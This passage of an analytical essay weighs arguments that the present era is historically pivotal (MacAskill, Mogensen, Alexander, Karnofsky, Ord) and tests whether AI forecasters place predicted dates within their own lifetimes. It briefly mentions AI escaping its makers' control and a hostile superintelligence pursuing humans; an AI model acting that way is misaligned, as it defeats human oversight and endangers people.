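That is about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack. MacAskill does not rely on the exact numbers. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in a hundred million, about the chance of winning the lottery.

One objection is that this comparison is far too wide. Nobody can reliably pass money to people living a million years from now, so a donor might only care whether we are more influential than people in the next thousand years. If a hundred billion people live in that time, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000. MacAskill agrees that this narrower claim is much more plausible, though he still thinks it unlikely.

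Toby Ord questioned the random draw and suggested a different prior, which gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill replied that any reasons for expecting early people to matter more should count as evidence rather than be built into the prior. He also objected that Ord's method would have implied that the most influential people were very likely already dead, and that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". Influence does differ from beauty in that people can affect only those who come after them, which gives early people an advantage. But MacAskill calculates that this advantage is small, since even the first person who ever lived has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle of the line.

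MacAskill thought the evidence for the hinge claim was far too weak to overcome such a low prior. He also found the claim "fishy" because bad reasoning could easily have produced it.

### Influence has risen with knowledge

MacAskill also has an argument that does not depend on any prior. He considers a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to do as much good as she could. She might have believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. She wouldn't have known about supervolcanoes or asteroid strikes, and couldn't have done anything about them if she had. Her moral beliefs would probably have misled her too, since most people around her thought slavery was part of the natural order. MacAskill thinks she should have passed her money on to us if she could.

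MacAskill thinks the comparison with 1970 is closer but leads to the same conclusion. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study the ethics of population size seriously only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill finds the same pattern even for people who care only about helping their contemporaries. In the 1920s, donors could not buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people, because the medicines did not exist.

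If growing knowledge has made people more influential over time, and knowledge keeps growing, then people after us should be more influential than we are. MacAskill does not conclude that altruists should save forever, because learning will slow down at some point and each generation that waits has less of the future left to affect.

### Mogensen's reply

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim is different from the usual one. It includes a guarantee that humanity has an immensely long future, whereas Parfit and others who call our time a hinge of history mean that our survival is in doubt. If we learned that MacAskill's version was true, we would have no reason to work on preventing extinction this century, because we would know that it wasn't going to happen.

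Mogensen's repair is to assume only that the *expected* future population is astronomical. The expected population is the average over all possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is, so it can be enormous even if there is a fair chance that humanity dies out soon. But it would be wrong to calculate the prior by dividing a million by the expected population, a shortcut that Mogensen sees suggested in an early draft by MacAskill.

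Gott's two urns, with 10 and 1,000 balls, help to explain why. If you pick an urn at random and draw a ball, the chance of getting number 1 is ½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1,000, or about 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the small urn, which you pick half the time and where the chance is 1 in 10. Using the average number of balls, 505, would give a chance of 1 in 505, or about 0.2%, which is far too low.

Mogensen applies the same reasoning to people. Let N be the number of people still to come, including those alive now, counted in millions. If N turns out to be *n*, the probability of being among the million most influential is 1/*n*. Averaging over all the possible values gives

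Pr(among the million most influential) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

where E stands for the expected value. The shortcut would be 1/E(N), which can be far smaller.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. Then N is 7,700, so this possibility contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is at least thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion, and the other 90% can only add to it. The 10% is illustrative, but much smaller chances of extinction would also greatly raise the prior.

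| Assumption about the people still to come | Prior of being among the million most influential |
|---|---|
| A trillion trillion people for certain | 1 in a million trillion |
| A hundred trillion people for certain | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% chance that the present generation is the last, otherwise a trillion trillion people | 1 in 7.7 million |
| 1% chance that it is the last, otherwise a trillion trillion | 1 in 770,000 |
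| 10% chance that it is the last, otherwise a trillion trillion | 1 in 77,000 |

Mogensen's arithmetic is right, but it supports the hinge claim less than it seems to. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which humanity dies out with us, where being in the top million only means outranking other people alive today. If humanity instead fills the galaxy, the prior probability that we are its most influential members is still one in a million trillion. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have endorsed the claim that if we survive the next few centuries, we will turn out to be among the most influential people of all time. Mogensen's averaging does not make that conditional claim more probable.

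MacAskill could try to recover a low prior by comparing us with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior probability that we are among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that a donor can't send money back in time, so the comparison has little bearing on whether to spend or save. Besides, MacAskill himself believes that we are more influential than anyone before us.

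That belief is also a problem for MacAskill's argument from rising knowledge, because under the self-sampling assumption the belief should start with a low probability, like any other claim that we hold a record. MacAskill could reply that if influence rises steadily, every generation holds the record in turn, so ours is unremarkable. But then he would need to show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, who were more influential than people in 800. Mogensen points out that MacAskill says little about this and mostly compares past people with us.

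Mogensen also doubts that MacAskill has a workable distinction between spending and investing. People in 1600 shaped everything that came after them, including us, so it is odd to call them less influential, as MacAskill can because he doesn't count the good they could have done by investing. But he counts recruiting more altruists as investing, while he seems to count shaping people's values through a religious institution as spending, and it is hard to see what principle separates the two. Even a clear upward trend in what spending can achieve would not be a reason to save if the good that people could do by investing had risen equally fast, because the two options would then have been equally good in every century.

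### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill has since moved away from his sceptical conclusion. In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, an early conference session, he already regretted that people had argued so much about the prior, and he called today's fast economic growth the best argument against that conclusion. He also wished he had stressed that a donor deciding when to give needs to know whether this year, rather than this century, is unusually influential.

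By 2025 he had gone further, calling the next five or ten years "a special time" for AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He argued that investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He also said that people who reasoned from the details of a particular trend had made better predictions about Covid, solar power and AI than people who expected the world to carry on much as before. He admitted that he had compared their records only informally, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, tend not to share his new views.

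Informal scorekeeping and a trend in investment could never raise a prior of one in a million trillion to a substantial probability. Either MacAskill now starts from a much higher prior, or he uses "special" to mean something far weaker than being among the million most influential people of all time.

### Influential times and transformative events

A lifetime prediction also differs from MacAskill's claim. If an asteroid that nobody could deflect killed everyone in 2060, that would be a transformative event, but the people of the 2050s would not be influential in his sense, because they could have done nothing about it. Conversely, a generation might be the most influential in history because it prevented a catastrophe, and never experience a transformative event.

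In Mogensen's example, someone who gives a 10% chance to the present generation being the last is already giving a 10% chance to a transformative event within present lifetimes. Their prior of being among the million most influential people, however, is about 1 in 77,000. The probabilities differ so much because extinction would happen to everyone alive at the time, and at most a million of those people could be among the million most influential.

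MacAskill's tiny prior doesn't carry over to lifetime predictions, but the self-sampling assumption does if one uses the right numbers. Suppose that a hundred trillion people will live, and that exactly one transformative event will happen, while 8 billion of them are alive. A person drawn at random then has a 1 in 12,500 chance of being alive for it, which is 8,000 times greater than the chance of being among the million most influential people. A second such event would roughly double the chance of being alive for one. The number of transformative events isn't fixed and could be zero, whereas there is always exactly one most influential million. Mogensen's correction applies here too, so someone who is unsure how long humanity will last has to work out the chance for each possible future and then average the results.

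Because knowledge grows, later people may well do more good with their money than we can, but that is no reason to expect a transformative event in 2500 rather than in 2050. Growing knowledge may even make an early date more likely for events that depend on human discoveries, since nobody in 1600 could have built a nuclear weapon. deBoer's claim that progress has slowed is more relevant, because slower progress would delay any event that depends on it.

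deBoer's 1 in 3,000 carries over only under strict conditions. It is the chance that a transformative event falls in a given century if there is exactly one such event in 300,000 years and it is equally likely to come in any of them. That might be reasonable for the largest asteroid strike. A singularity needs computers, which people have had for less than a hundred of those years.

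## The case that our own time is measurably unusual

Nuclear weapons, like computers, have existed for less than a hundred of deBoer's 300,000 years, a fact Scott Alexander uses against him in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thinks humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, 41 years before he wrote, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If near misses were equally likely in any of the 250,000 years that modern humans have existed, the chance of the worst one falling in the last 41 would be about 1 in 6,000. The chance would be similarly small if the worst one was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

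Alexander's weaker example is his claim that the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years also came during deBoer's lifetime. He concedes in a footnote that a larger change occurred about 130,000 years ago, though it took several thousand years.

Coincidences like these are easy to find after the fact, because almost every lifetime contains a record of some kind. Petrov's false alarm is an exception. People had to invent nuclear missiles before a false alarm about them could nearly start a war, so the worst near miss was always likely to come late in history.

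### How much of history falls within one life

Alexander thinks calendar years are the wrong unit for measuring history when the event in question is something people have to invent. The share of history that falls within deBoer's lifetime depends greatly on the unit used.

| Clock | What Alexander compares | Share within deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | A 100-year life and 300,000 years | 0.03% |
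| People | Those alive now and all those ever born | 7% |
| World output, in dollars | Growth during his life and all growth so far | 66% |
| World output, logarithm | The same | 20% |
| Productivity | The same | 35% |
| Productivity, logarithm | The same | 15% |

The 7% includes only people alive at a single moment. Alexander estimates that by the time someone dies, about 10% of all humans will have been alive at some point during that person's life. The share is even higher if we count years lived instead of people. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, says that a hundred billion people came before us, and that life expectancy stayed between 20 and 30 for most of the last 10,000 years, compared with 72 today. If the hundred billion lived 25 years on average, the 8 billion people alive now will account for almost a fifth of all the years lived by everyone born so far.

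Alexander first measures progress by world output, which rose from about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born to about $120 trillion now. By this measure, two-thirds of all the growth in history happened in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander thinks this exaggerates recent progress. If the invention of farming raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, and a new tractor raises it from 10,000 to 10,100, the tractor adds more bushels but improves the harvest by only 1%, while farming multiplied it by ten. He therefore prefers the logarithm of output, which counts every doubling equally. By that measure, about 20% of progress happened in deBoer's lifetime.

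Alexander uses the productivity figures to answer people who think progress has slowed. Total factor productivity is the part of output that economists cannot explain by counting workers and machines, so they often use it as a rough measure of technology. It grew faster in the mid-twentieth century than it does now, but Alexander still gets a share of 15% on a logarithmic scale. He estimated this by eye from a paper, and he admits that defining a lifespan differently could change his results by a factor of two or three.

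From these figures, his best guess is a 15% chance that the most exciting technological advance so far came during deBoer's life. That is 450 times deBoer's corrected figure, and most of the difference comes from the choice of clock. deBoer could object that people who want to feel important will choose a clock that makes their own time look important.

Some independent evidence supports Alexander's choice. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that reference books may favour the recent past. But the years after 1500 make up about 0.01% of the period and fill 85% of the pages. If inventions were in fact spread evenly over calendar years, Asimov would have had to overlook thousands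 of early ones for every one he included.

### From 15% to 30%

To move from past inventions to the singularity, Alexander uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of it as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Such a change has happened twice, so he doubles his 15% and concludes that there is about a 30% chance of another during our lifetime. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

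Adding two chances gives the expected number of changes, which is higher than the probability of at least one because both could happen. Two independent 15% chances give a 28% chance of at least one change, rather than 30%. The difference is small here, but if there had been ten such changes in the past, Alexander's method would give a 150% chance of another.

A more serious problem is that the 15% is a share of progress that has already happened. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions both took place before deBoer was born. To turn Alexander's number into a forecast, we have to assume that such changes will keep coming at the same rate per unit of progress, and that the rest of deBoer's life will bring as much progress as the part he has already lived. Both might be true, but two past events are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a rate half or twice as high would fit the record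 almost as well.

The answer also depends on the starting date. Output tripled during deBoer's life, so if that was 20% of all logarithmic growth, output must have grown about 240-fold in total, from about $500 billion a year. That starting level is far too high for a world without farms. Ord's figures imply that about six million people were alive just before farming began. If they lived on two dollars a day, they produced about $4.4 billion a year. Measured from that level to $120 trillion, only 11% of logarithmic growth happened during deBoer's life. Doubling the assumed income of foragers hardly changes that share.

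Alexander's 20% therefore counts growth from some time after farming began, but his doubling includes farming as one of the two great changes. If we count growth from just before farming, the same method gives about a 20% chance of another change, and if we count from the first humans, the chance is lower. His 30% is better understood as a rough upper estimate, but the corrected figure is still far above 1 in 3,000.

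Alexander is less sure about an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of all the people who had ever lived would be alive to see it. He uses this figure to show that being in the last generation wouldn't be an absurd coincidence, but he recognises that it isn't the probability that the world will end soon. Humanity might last for millions of years, and the final generation would then be a much smaller share of all the people who had ever lived.

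### Growth that cannot continue for 10,000 years

Karnofsky argues from the future instead. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year, which is less than its recent rate. It then doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it within 8,200 years without travelling far faster than light. So each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth at this rate can't last another 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming.

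Some readers objected that economic value can grow without using more matter, since people could keep finding better ways to arrange the same atoms. Karnofsky (2021), in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers that getting this much value from an atom might mean redesigning human experience. If so, continued growth would change human life beyond recognition, which would itself be a transformation.

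Karnofsky sees three ways for the present pattern to end. Growth could slow and stop, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could accelerate until it reached physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20 years.

Karnofsky thinks an acceleration would be in line with past growth. The economist David Roodman fitted a curve to economic history that reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky doesn't take the infinity literally, and he acknowledges a debate about whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve. Von Foerster's population curve also went to infinity, and its failure shows that a good fit to the past is weak evidence that growth will explode.

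The argument about atoms is much stronger, but it supports a more modest conclusion. Growth at today's rate can continue for at most about 82 more centuries, so Karnofsky calls ours one of the roughly 80 fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. If this growth is equally likely to end in any of those 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in this one is 1.2%. It could also end through a slow decline in the growth rate, which nobody would call a transformative event.

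Karnofsky reports that many readers responded by asking him to call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he explains that he tries to view the economy as an observer billions of years old would, for whom today's growth has only just begun. This is a reasonable way to see that our era is odd, but judging a prediction for 2060 requires a shorter timescale.

### Is every view of the future strange?

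In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky extends the argument about growth to the future of the galaxy. He thinks advanced AI could speed up science so much this century that our descendants would soon begin to settle other stars. That would place us at the very start of the period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. He admits that the claim sounds like a delusion of grandeur, which he says was probably the main reason he doubted it for years.

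But Karnofsky thinks the alternatives are strange too. If settlement of the galaxy began 500 years from now, or even 100,000, the delay would be too small to see on a chart of the galaxy's billions of years of history, and we would still be among the first tiny fraction of all the people who will ever live. The remaining possibility is that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many ways this could happen, including extinction and some permanent obstacle to space travel. He gives them a combined probability of more than 50%, but thinks it would take extraordinary confidence to rule out settlement completely.

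This last step shifts from whether our position in history is strange to whether a belief about the future is. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years and then dies out, the twenty-first century might be fairly ordinary. Karnofsky finds that view strange because of the confidence it would take to be sure of it, not because of the position in history it gives us. And since he considers it more likely than not that settlement will never happen, he can't conclude that our position must be strange whatever the truth is.

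The 100,000-year possibility is also much less dramatic for anyone alive today. If the settlement of other stars begins at a random point in that period, an 80-year life has a 1 in 1,250 chance of including the start. Karnofsky concedes that the slower view lacks urgency for our generation. 80,000 Hours, in an introduction to his ideas, also allows that the most exciting events may be generations away.

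### Parfit's and Ord's dangerous centuries

Parfit gave surprisingly little argument for calling our time the hinge of history. MacAskill quotes him as writing in 2011 that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people would soon have even greater power to transform their surroundings and themselves. Parfit wrote that if they used this power wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy.

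In a 2015 talk, Parfit explained that settling several planets would end the danger, because a disaster such as a large asteroid could then no longer kill everyone. He also thought it fairly likely that there was no other intelligent life in the observable universe, so our extinction might prevent a civilisation that could have lasted billions of years.

The asteroid is a poor example because the risk is tiny. MacAskill puts the chance of a large enough collision at about one in a hundred million per year, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. Settling Mars would do little to protect people from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them there.

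Ord makes a more detailed case based on the dangers people have created for themselves. He traces a rise in human power through farming, science and industry. Farming cut the land needed to feed each person by a factor of a hundred, which allowed cities and states to form. Industry let income grow faster than population for the first time. Before industrialization, 19 out of 20 people lived on less than two dollars a day, compared with one in ten now. Ord argues that the danger from human technology overtook the danger from nature with the first atomic bomb in 1945, and that our wisdom has not kept up with our power.

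Ord uses an incident near Cuba in October 1962 to show how little protected us from nuclear war. American ships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, the two men's agreement would have been enough to fire, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord estimates that the Cuban Missile Crisis as a whole had a 10% to 50% chance of becoming a nuclear war, though he stresses that such a war might well not have ended civilisation.

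Ord uses the term *existential catastrophe* for anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. He puts the risk of one at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have slightly less than a half chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for four centuries and a 16% chance for ten. Ord therefore expects the dangerous period to last no more than a few centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or suffer a catastrophe. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he believes we will never face a more dangerous time.

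If Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk per century is right, the risk over an 80-year life is about 14%, so expecting a catastrophe within one's lifetime isn't absurd, although it is still unlikely to happen. But the estimate is his best guess, and almost two-thirds of it comes from AI that its makers fail to control. Someone who doubts predictions about AI will doubt most of the estimate too, so it isn't independent support for those predictions. The history of nuclear weapons avoids this problem because the bombs and the close calls are documented. It shows that people can now do far more damage than they could in 1900, but not how likely they are to kill everyone.

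### Why slower growth matters

The usual reply, which deBoer makes, is that the fast growth is already ending. MacAskill calls the last 250 years an anomaly and adds a demographic reason to expect slower growth. He cites the economist Charles Jones's work on how shrinking populations affect growth. Fewer people means fewer researchers, so new ideas may arrive more slowly.

But growth can slow a great deal and still be much faster than it was for most of history. From the beginning of farming to about 1800, the world's population rose from roughly six million to a billion, or about 0.05% a year. Output grew at about the same rate, because income per person hardly changed. Someone who lived for 80 years in that era would typically have seen the world economy grow by 4%. Since the early 1980s, output has grown by about 2.7% a year, which would multiply it more than eightfold in 80 years. Even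 at half that rate, it would almost triple.

A slowdown still weakens Alexander's forecast. If great changes depend on progress, and the next forty years bring half as much progress as the last forty, his expected number of great changes falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the chance of at least one falls to about 14%. If growth stops, the argument gives no reason to expect another great change. Our time would still be highly unusual, but deBoer would be right that no transformation was coming.

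Karnofsky thinks AI could reverse the slowdown by doing the work of additional researchers. He may be right, but this is a prediction about a particular technology, and people deciding whether to trust such predictions can't assume it is true.

### A few unusual centuries and a single life

MacAskill takes rapid progress seriously because faster invention makes people more likely to reach the few technologies that determine what happens next. But he points out that this gives no reason to single out our own century from others in the next few thousand years. Parfit's claim also covered "the next few centuries", and most of the people who will live in them have not been born.

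How much this weakens a lifetime prediction depends on how long the unusual period lasts. The table assumes that exactly one transformative event happens during the period, that the event is equally likely in every year of the period, and that an 80-year life falls entirely within the period.

| Length of the period | Chance that the event falls within an 80-year life |
|---|---|
| 300 years, roughly Parfit's and Ord's "few centuries" | 27% |
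| 1,000 years | 8% |
| 8,200 years, Karnofsky's limit for today's growth | 1% |
| 300,000 years, deBoer's span for our species | 0.03% |

These percentages are too high if the event may never happen. On Ord's account, people could end the dangerous period by reducing the risk over several generations, without any single event changing human life. Assuming that every year is equally likely also overstates the chance for people who live during the slower part of the period. People alive now have a larger chance than the table gives them if progress is about to slow down, because more of the remaining progress will come early, and a smaller chance if it is about to accelerate, unless the acceleration begins while they are still alive.

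Ord does not think the importance of the era justifies confidence about dates. In a later essay on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person), he argues that most people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates rather than settle on an early or late one.

A forecaster's age matters as well, because older forecasters have fewer years left in which to see the event. If the event is certain to happen in the next 300 years and equally likely in each of them, a 25-year-old who expects to live to 85 has a 20% chance of seeing it. A 75-year-old who expects to live to 85 has about a 3% chance. Both live in the same unusual era, so the era can't explain why the 75-year-old would be as confident of seeing the event as the 25-year-old.

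## Whether forecasters really place events within their own lives

Testing whether people fit their predictions to their own remaining years requires a large set of dated predictions and the age of each predictor. For *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly and a researcher gathered every singularity prediction they could find, along with the predictors' ages. Half of the predictions placed the singularity within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100.

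Half is less than the "most" in Kelly's law, and Kelly reached half only by assuming that people live to 100. In the same post, he expects baby boomers to live to about 80. Someone who was 50 in 2007 would turn 80 in 2037 and 100 in 2057. A singularity in 2040, the average date Kelly gives, would come three years after that person's death if they lived to 80, and seventeen years before it if they lived to 100. If Kelly had used 80 throughout, his share of lifetime predictions could only have gone down.

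### Turning 95 predictions into single dates

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on a better-documented collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. Some were arguments that a machine could never think, and others described what would follow if somebody built a thinking machine. Only 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

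Few of the 95 named a single year, so Armstrong converted each of them by a set of rules:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so 2010 to 2031 became 2020.
- If the predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction was a survey of experts, he took the median expert's answer and counted the survey once.
- If the predictor gave a date only for a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged, because the list had about as many of one kind as of the other.

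The rules left some difficult choices that could decide whether a prediction fell within the predictor's life. Suppose a woman of 25 wrote in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive "during this century", and expected to die at 80, in 2055. Her predicted date is 2050, within her expected lifetime, if her phrase is read as a range and the midpoint is used, but 2100, 45 years after she expected to die, if it is read as a deadline.

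Armstrong and Sotala were able to estimate the predictor's expected year of death for 55 of the predictions. If the strong lifetime pattern held, the predicted dates would cluster around those years. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years before or after the expected death, and they concluded that the evidence did not support Kelly's law.

### Thirty-seven people and their expected deaths

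In *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier blog post on the same collection, Armstrong reported 6 of 37, or 16%. The figures differ mainly because some people predicted more than once. Sotala explained in the comments that he had kept only each person's earliest prediction, so that a few people who made many predictions would not dominate a small sample.

The 55 in the paper probably include the repeats. Sotala dropped 19 repeats from his 65 usable predictions, which left 46. Adding those 19 to the 37 gives 56, one more than the paper's number. The nine people included in the 46 but not the 37 seem to have had no age on record. Sotala could tell that they would be dead by the very distant dates they predicted, but he couldn't calculate for how many years.

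He published the 37 gaps between predicted date and expected death, assuming that everyone lives to 80. The median predicted date is two years after expected death. This doesn't establish the strong pattern, because a median near zero means only that about half the gaps lie on each side of it. The median could be near zero even if few predictions fell close to the predictor's expected death.

The gaps between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's death are widely scattered, but the strong pattern requires them to cluster around zero. The middle half range from about 10 years before death to about 30 years after. Two people expected AI to arrive 41 years before they would die, and one expected it 184 years after.

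| Predicted date compared with expected death | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 17 or more years before | 8 |
| 6 to 16 years before | 7 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 16 years after | 4 |
| 17 or more years after | 12 |

The three middle rows each cover eleven years. If people had chosen their dates with their own deaths in mind, the row around death should contain many more people than the rows on either side, but the row before it contains slightly more. In Kelly's account, Maes's colleagues chose dates just before their deaths, but only three of the 37 dates in the table fall between five years before the expected death and the year of death.

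Sotala's estimates of lifespan were crude. He set the life expectancy of anyone over 80 at their current age, so an 82-year-old who expected AI in three years was recorded as predicting it three years after their death, although most 82-year-olds live for several more years. Better life tables would change some of the gaps between predicted date and expected death, but dates that are decades apart would still not form a cluster.

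### Lifetime predictions and the ages of the people who made them

The weak lifetime pattern requires only that the predicted date come before the predictor's death. Of the 65 predictions Sotala counted, 31 (48%) met this condition. When he counted each person once, 19 of 46 (41%) did. Neither is a majority, but people may still make lifetime predictions more often than chance would explain, because the chance rate could be even lower.

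AI Impacts used a later version of the same data to test whether a predictor's age correlates with the number of years to the predicted date. A correlation runs from −1 to +1. Suppose everyone expects to die at 80 and predicts that AI will arrive when they are 78. A 30-year-old then predicts AI in 48 years, a 50-year-old in 28 and a 70-year-old in 8. Each extra year of age shortens the predicted wait by one year, so the correlation is −1. If people ignore their ages, it should be close to zero.

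The actual correlation between age and horizon was −0.017. Squaring it shows that a straight-line relation with age could account for about 0.03% of the variation in horizons. Older people expected AI sooner, but by too little to matter.

With so few predictions, though, the test can't rule out a modest relation. If AI Impacts had about 65 predictions with known ages, the result would be compatible with a true correlation between roughly −0.26 and +0.23. A few predictions of dates more than a century away could also hide a pattern among the nearer ones. Some older people may therefore tend to choose earlier dates, but the strong pattern would need a correlation far closer to −1.

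AI Impacts suggests that Maes could still have been right about her own colleagues because they were predicting mind copying, which might save a person from dying, whereas human-level AI would not obviously do so. If fear of death influences the predicted dates, it should have the most effect on predictions of events that might prevent death. This suggestion remains untested because Maes's data are lost. Kelly's collection also concerned an event that might prevent death, the singularity, yet only half of its predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime.

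### Twenty years ahead

The clearest pattern in the 95 predictions is that 36% of them placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These were 21 of the 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs.

Like Ines's fixed 20-year horizon, this habit produces predictions within forecasters' own lifetimes even if they never think about death. If a forecaster expects to live to 80, every date 16 to 25 years ahead falls within her expected lifetime when she is 50, about half do when she is 60, and none do when she is 70.

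The same habit can put predicted dates close to the forecaster's expected death. If 34% of expert predictions lie 16 to 25 years ahead and are spread evenly over those ten years, about 20% lie 20 to 25 years ahead. For a 55-year-old who expects to live to 80, all of those dates fall within five years of expected death. Armstrong and Sotala's 22% is about what one would expect from such forecasters if none of them had considered how long they would live.

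Armstrong and Sotala call the preference for 16 to 25 years weak evidence, and selection bias in the collection of predictions makes it weaker. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the collection has the same selection problem as Maes's chart, because people with distant dates are less likely to make them public. People who thought AI impossible had no date to give. The collection may therefore overstate how often people in general expect AI within 25 years or within their own lives.

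Another reader redrew the chart and thought that many of the early predictions were aimed at the year 2000, regardless of when they were made. Four people named 2200, another round number. A popular target year doesn't change as the predictor ages, and neither does a date under the strong pattern, so only a comparison of people of different ages can distinguish the two. A third reader warned that the clusters may not be real, since a few dozen points often seem to form groups by chance.

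### How many lifetime predictions chance would produce

A fair test of the weak pattern compares the observed share of lifetime predictions with the share that the same ages and the same horizons would produce if nobody had matched one to the other. To calculate it, list the years each person has left and the horizons they gave, then pair every person with every horizon. If *n* people have L₁, L₂ and so on years left and gave horizons h₁, h₂ and so on, then

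chance rate = (number of pairs with hⱼ < Lᵢ) / n²

In an invented example, two groups of five people all expect to live to 80. Each person in the first group predicts that the event will happen two years before they expect to die. Everyone in the second group predicts that it will happen in 20 years.

| Age | Years left | Horizon in the first group | Horizon in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
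| 30 | 50 | 48 | 20 |
| 45 | 35 | 33 | 20 |
| 55 | 25 | 23 | 20 |
| 65 | 15 | 13 | 20 |
| 75 | 5 | 3 | 20 |

All five people in the first group predicted that the event would happen within their own lifetimes. Pairing each person with each of the five horizons gives 25 pairs, and the event comes before death in 15 of them, or 60%. The observed 100% is well above that chance rate, so this group shows the weak pattern. It shows the strong pattern even more clearly, since all five predicted dates fall within five years of death, compared with 5 of the 25 pairs.

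In the second group, three of the five people, also 60%, predicted the event within their own lifetimes. All five have the same 20-year horizon, so exchanging horizons changes nothing. The chance rate is therefore also 60%, and the group shows no lifetime pattern. A critic who saw only that most of the group expected the event in their own lifetimes could mistake the effect of a 20-year horizon for such a pattern.

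A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed this comparison for the real data, and the reply was that the result looked roughly like random pairing. This was judged by eye, but AI Impacts' correlation makes it plausible. If age and horizon are almost unrelated, randomly reassigning the horizons among forecasters should leave the number of lifetime predictions about the same.

Random pairing should mix only predictions from about the same year, because forecasters in 1965 and 2010 knew different things and may have belonged to professions with different typical ages. It also can't detect a motive that a whole generation shares. If everyone in a field were 50 and chose a horizon of 25 years in the hope of seeing the event, swapping their horizons would change nothing. Nor does random pairing correct for missing predictions from people who expected a distant date but didn't say so.

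### What surveys have found since 2016

Surveys partly solve the problem that people who expect distant dates may not volunteer predictions, because researchers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals several times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last two columns assume a life of 80 years, and the final one also assumes a group spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 75.

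| Year of survey | Date with a 50% chance | Horizon | Age below which a person would live to see it | Share of the imagined group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 35 | 20% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | 43 | 36% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 56 | 62% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 62 | 74% |

The 2016 horizon of 45 years was far longer than the 16 to 25 years common in Armstrong and Sotala's collection four years earlier. The definitions differ, but one would expect this gap if people who think the event is near are the ones who make their predictions public. A 50-year-old researcher who accepted the 2016 date was predicting that the event would happen when they were 95.

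Neither the strong pattern nor a fixed horizon can explain how the predicted dates changed. With a fixed horizon of 45 years, the 2024 respondents would have said 2069, but they said 2042. Under the strong pattern, the date should follow the respondents' expected deaths. For it to move 19 years earlier, the 2024 respondents would have had to be born about 19 years earlier, on average, than those in 2016, which is hardly believable in a field that keeps recruiting students. The biggest change, 12 years, came between 2022 and 2023, and the release of ChatGPT in that interval is a more likely cause than the respondents' ages.

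The figures describe each group as a whole, so they can't show how individual answers varied with age. Portfolio adds that only about 10% of the researchers invited in the latest round replied, and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

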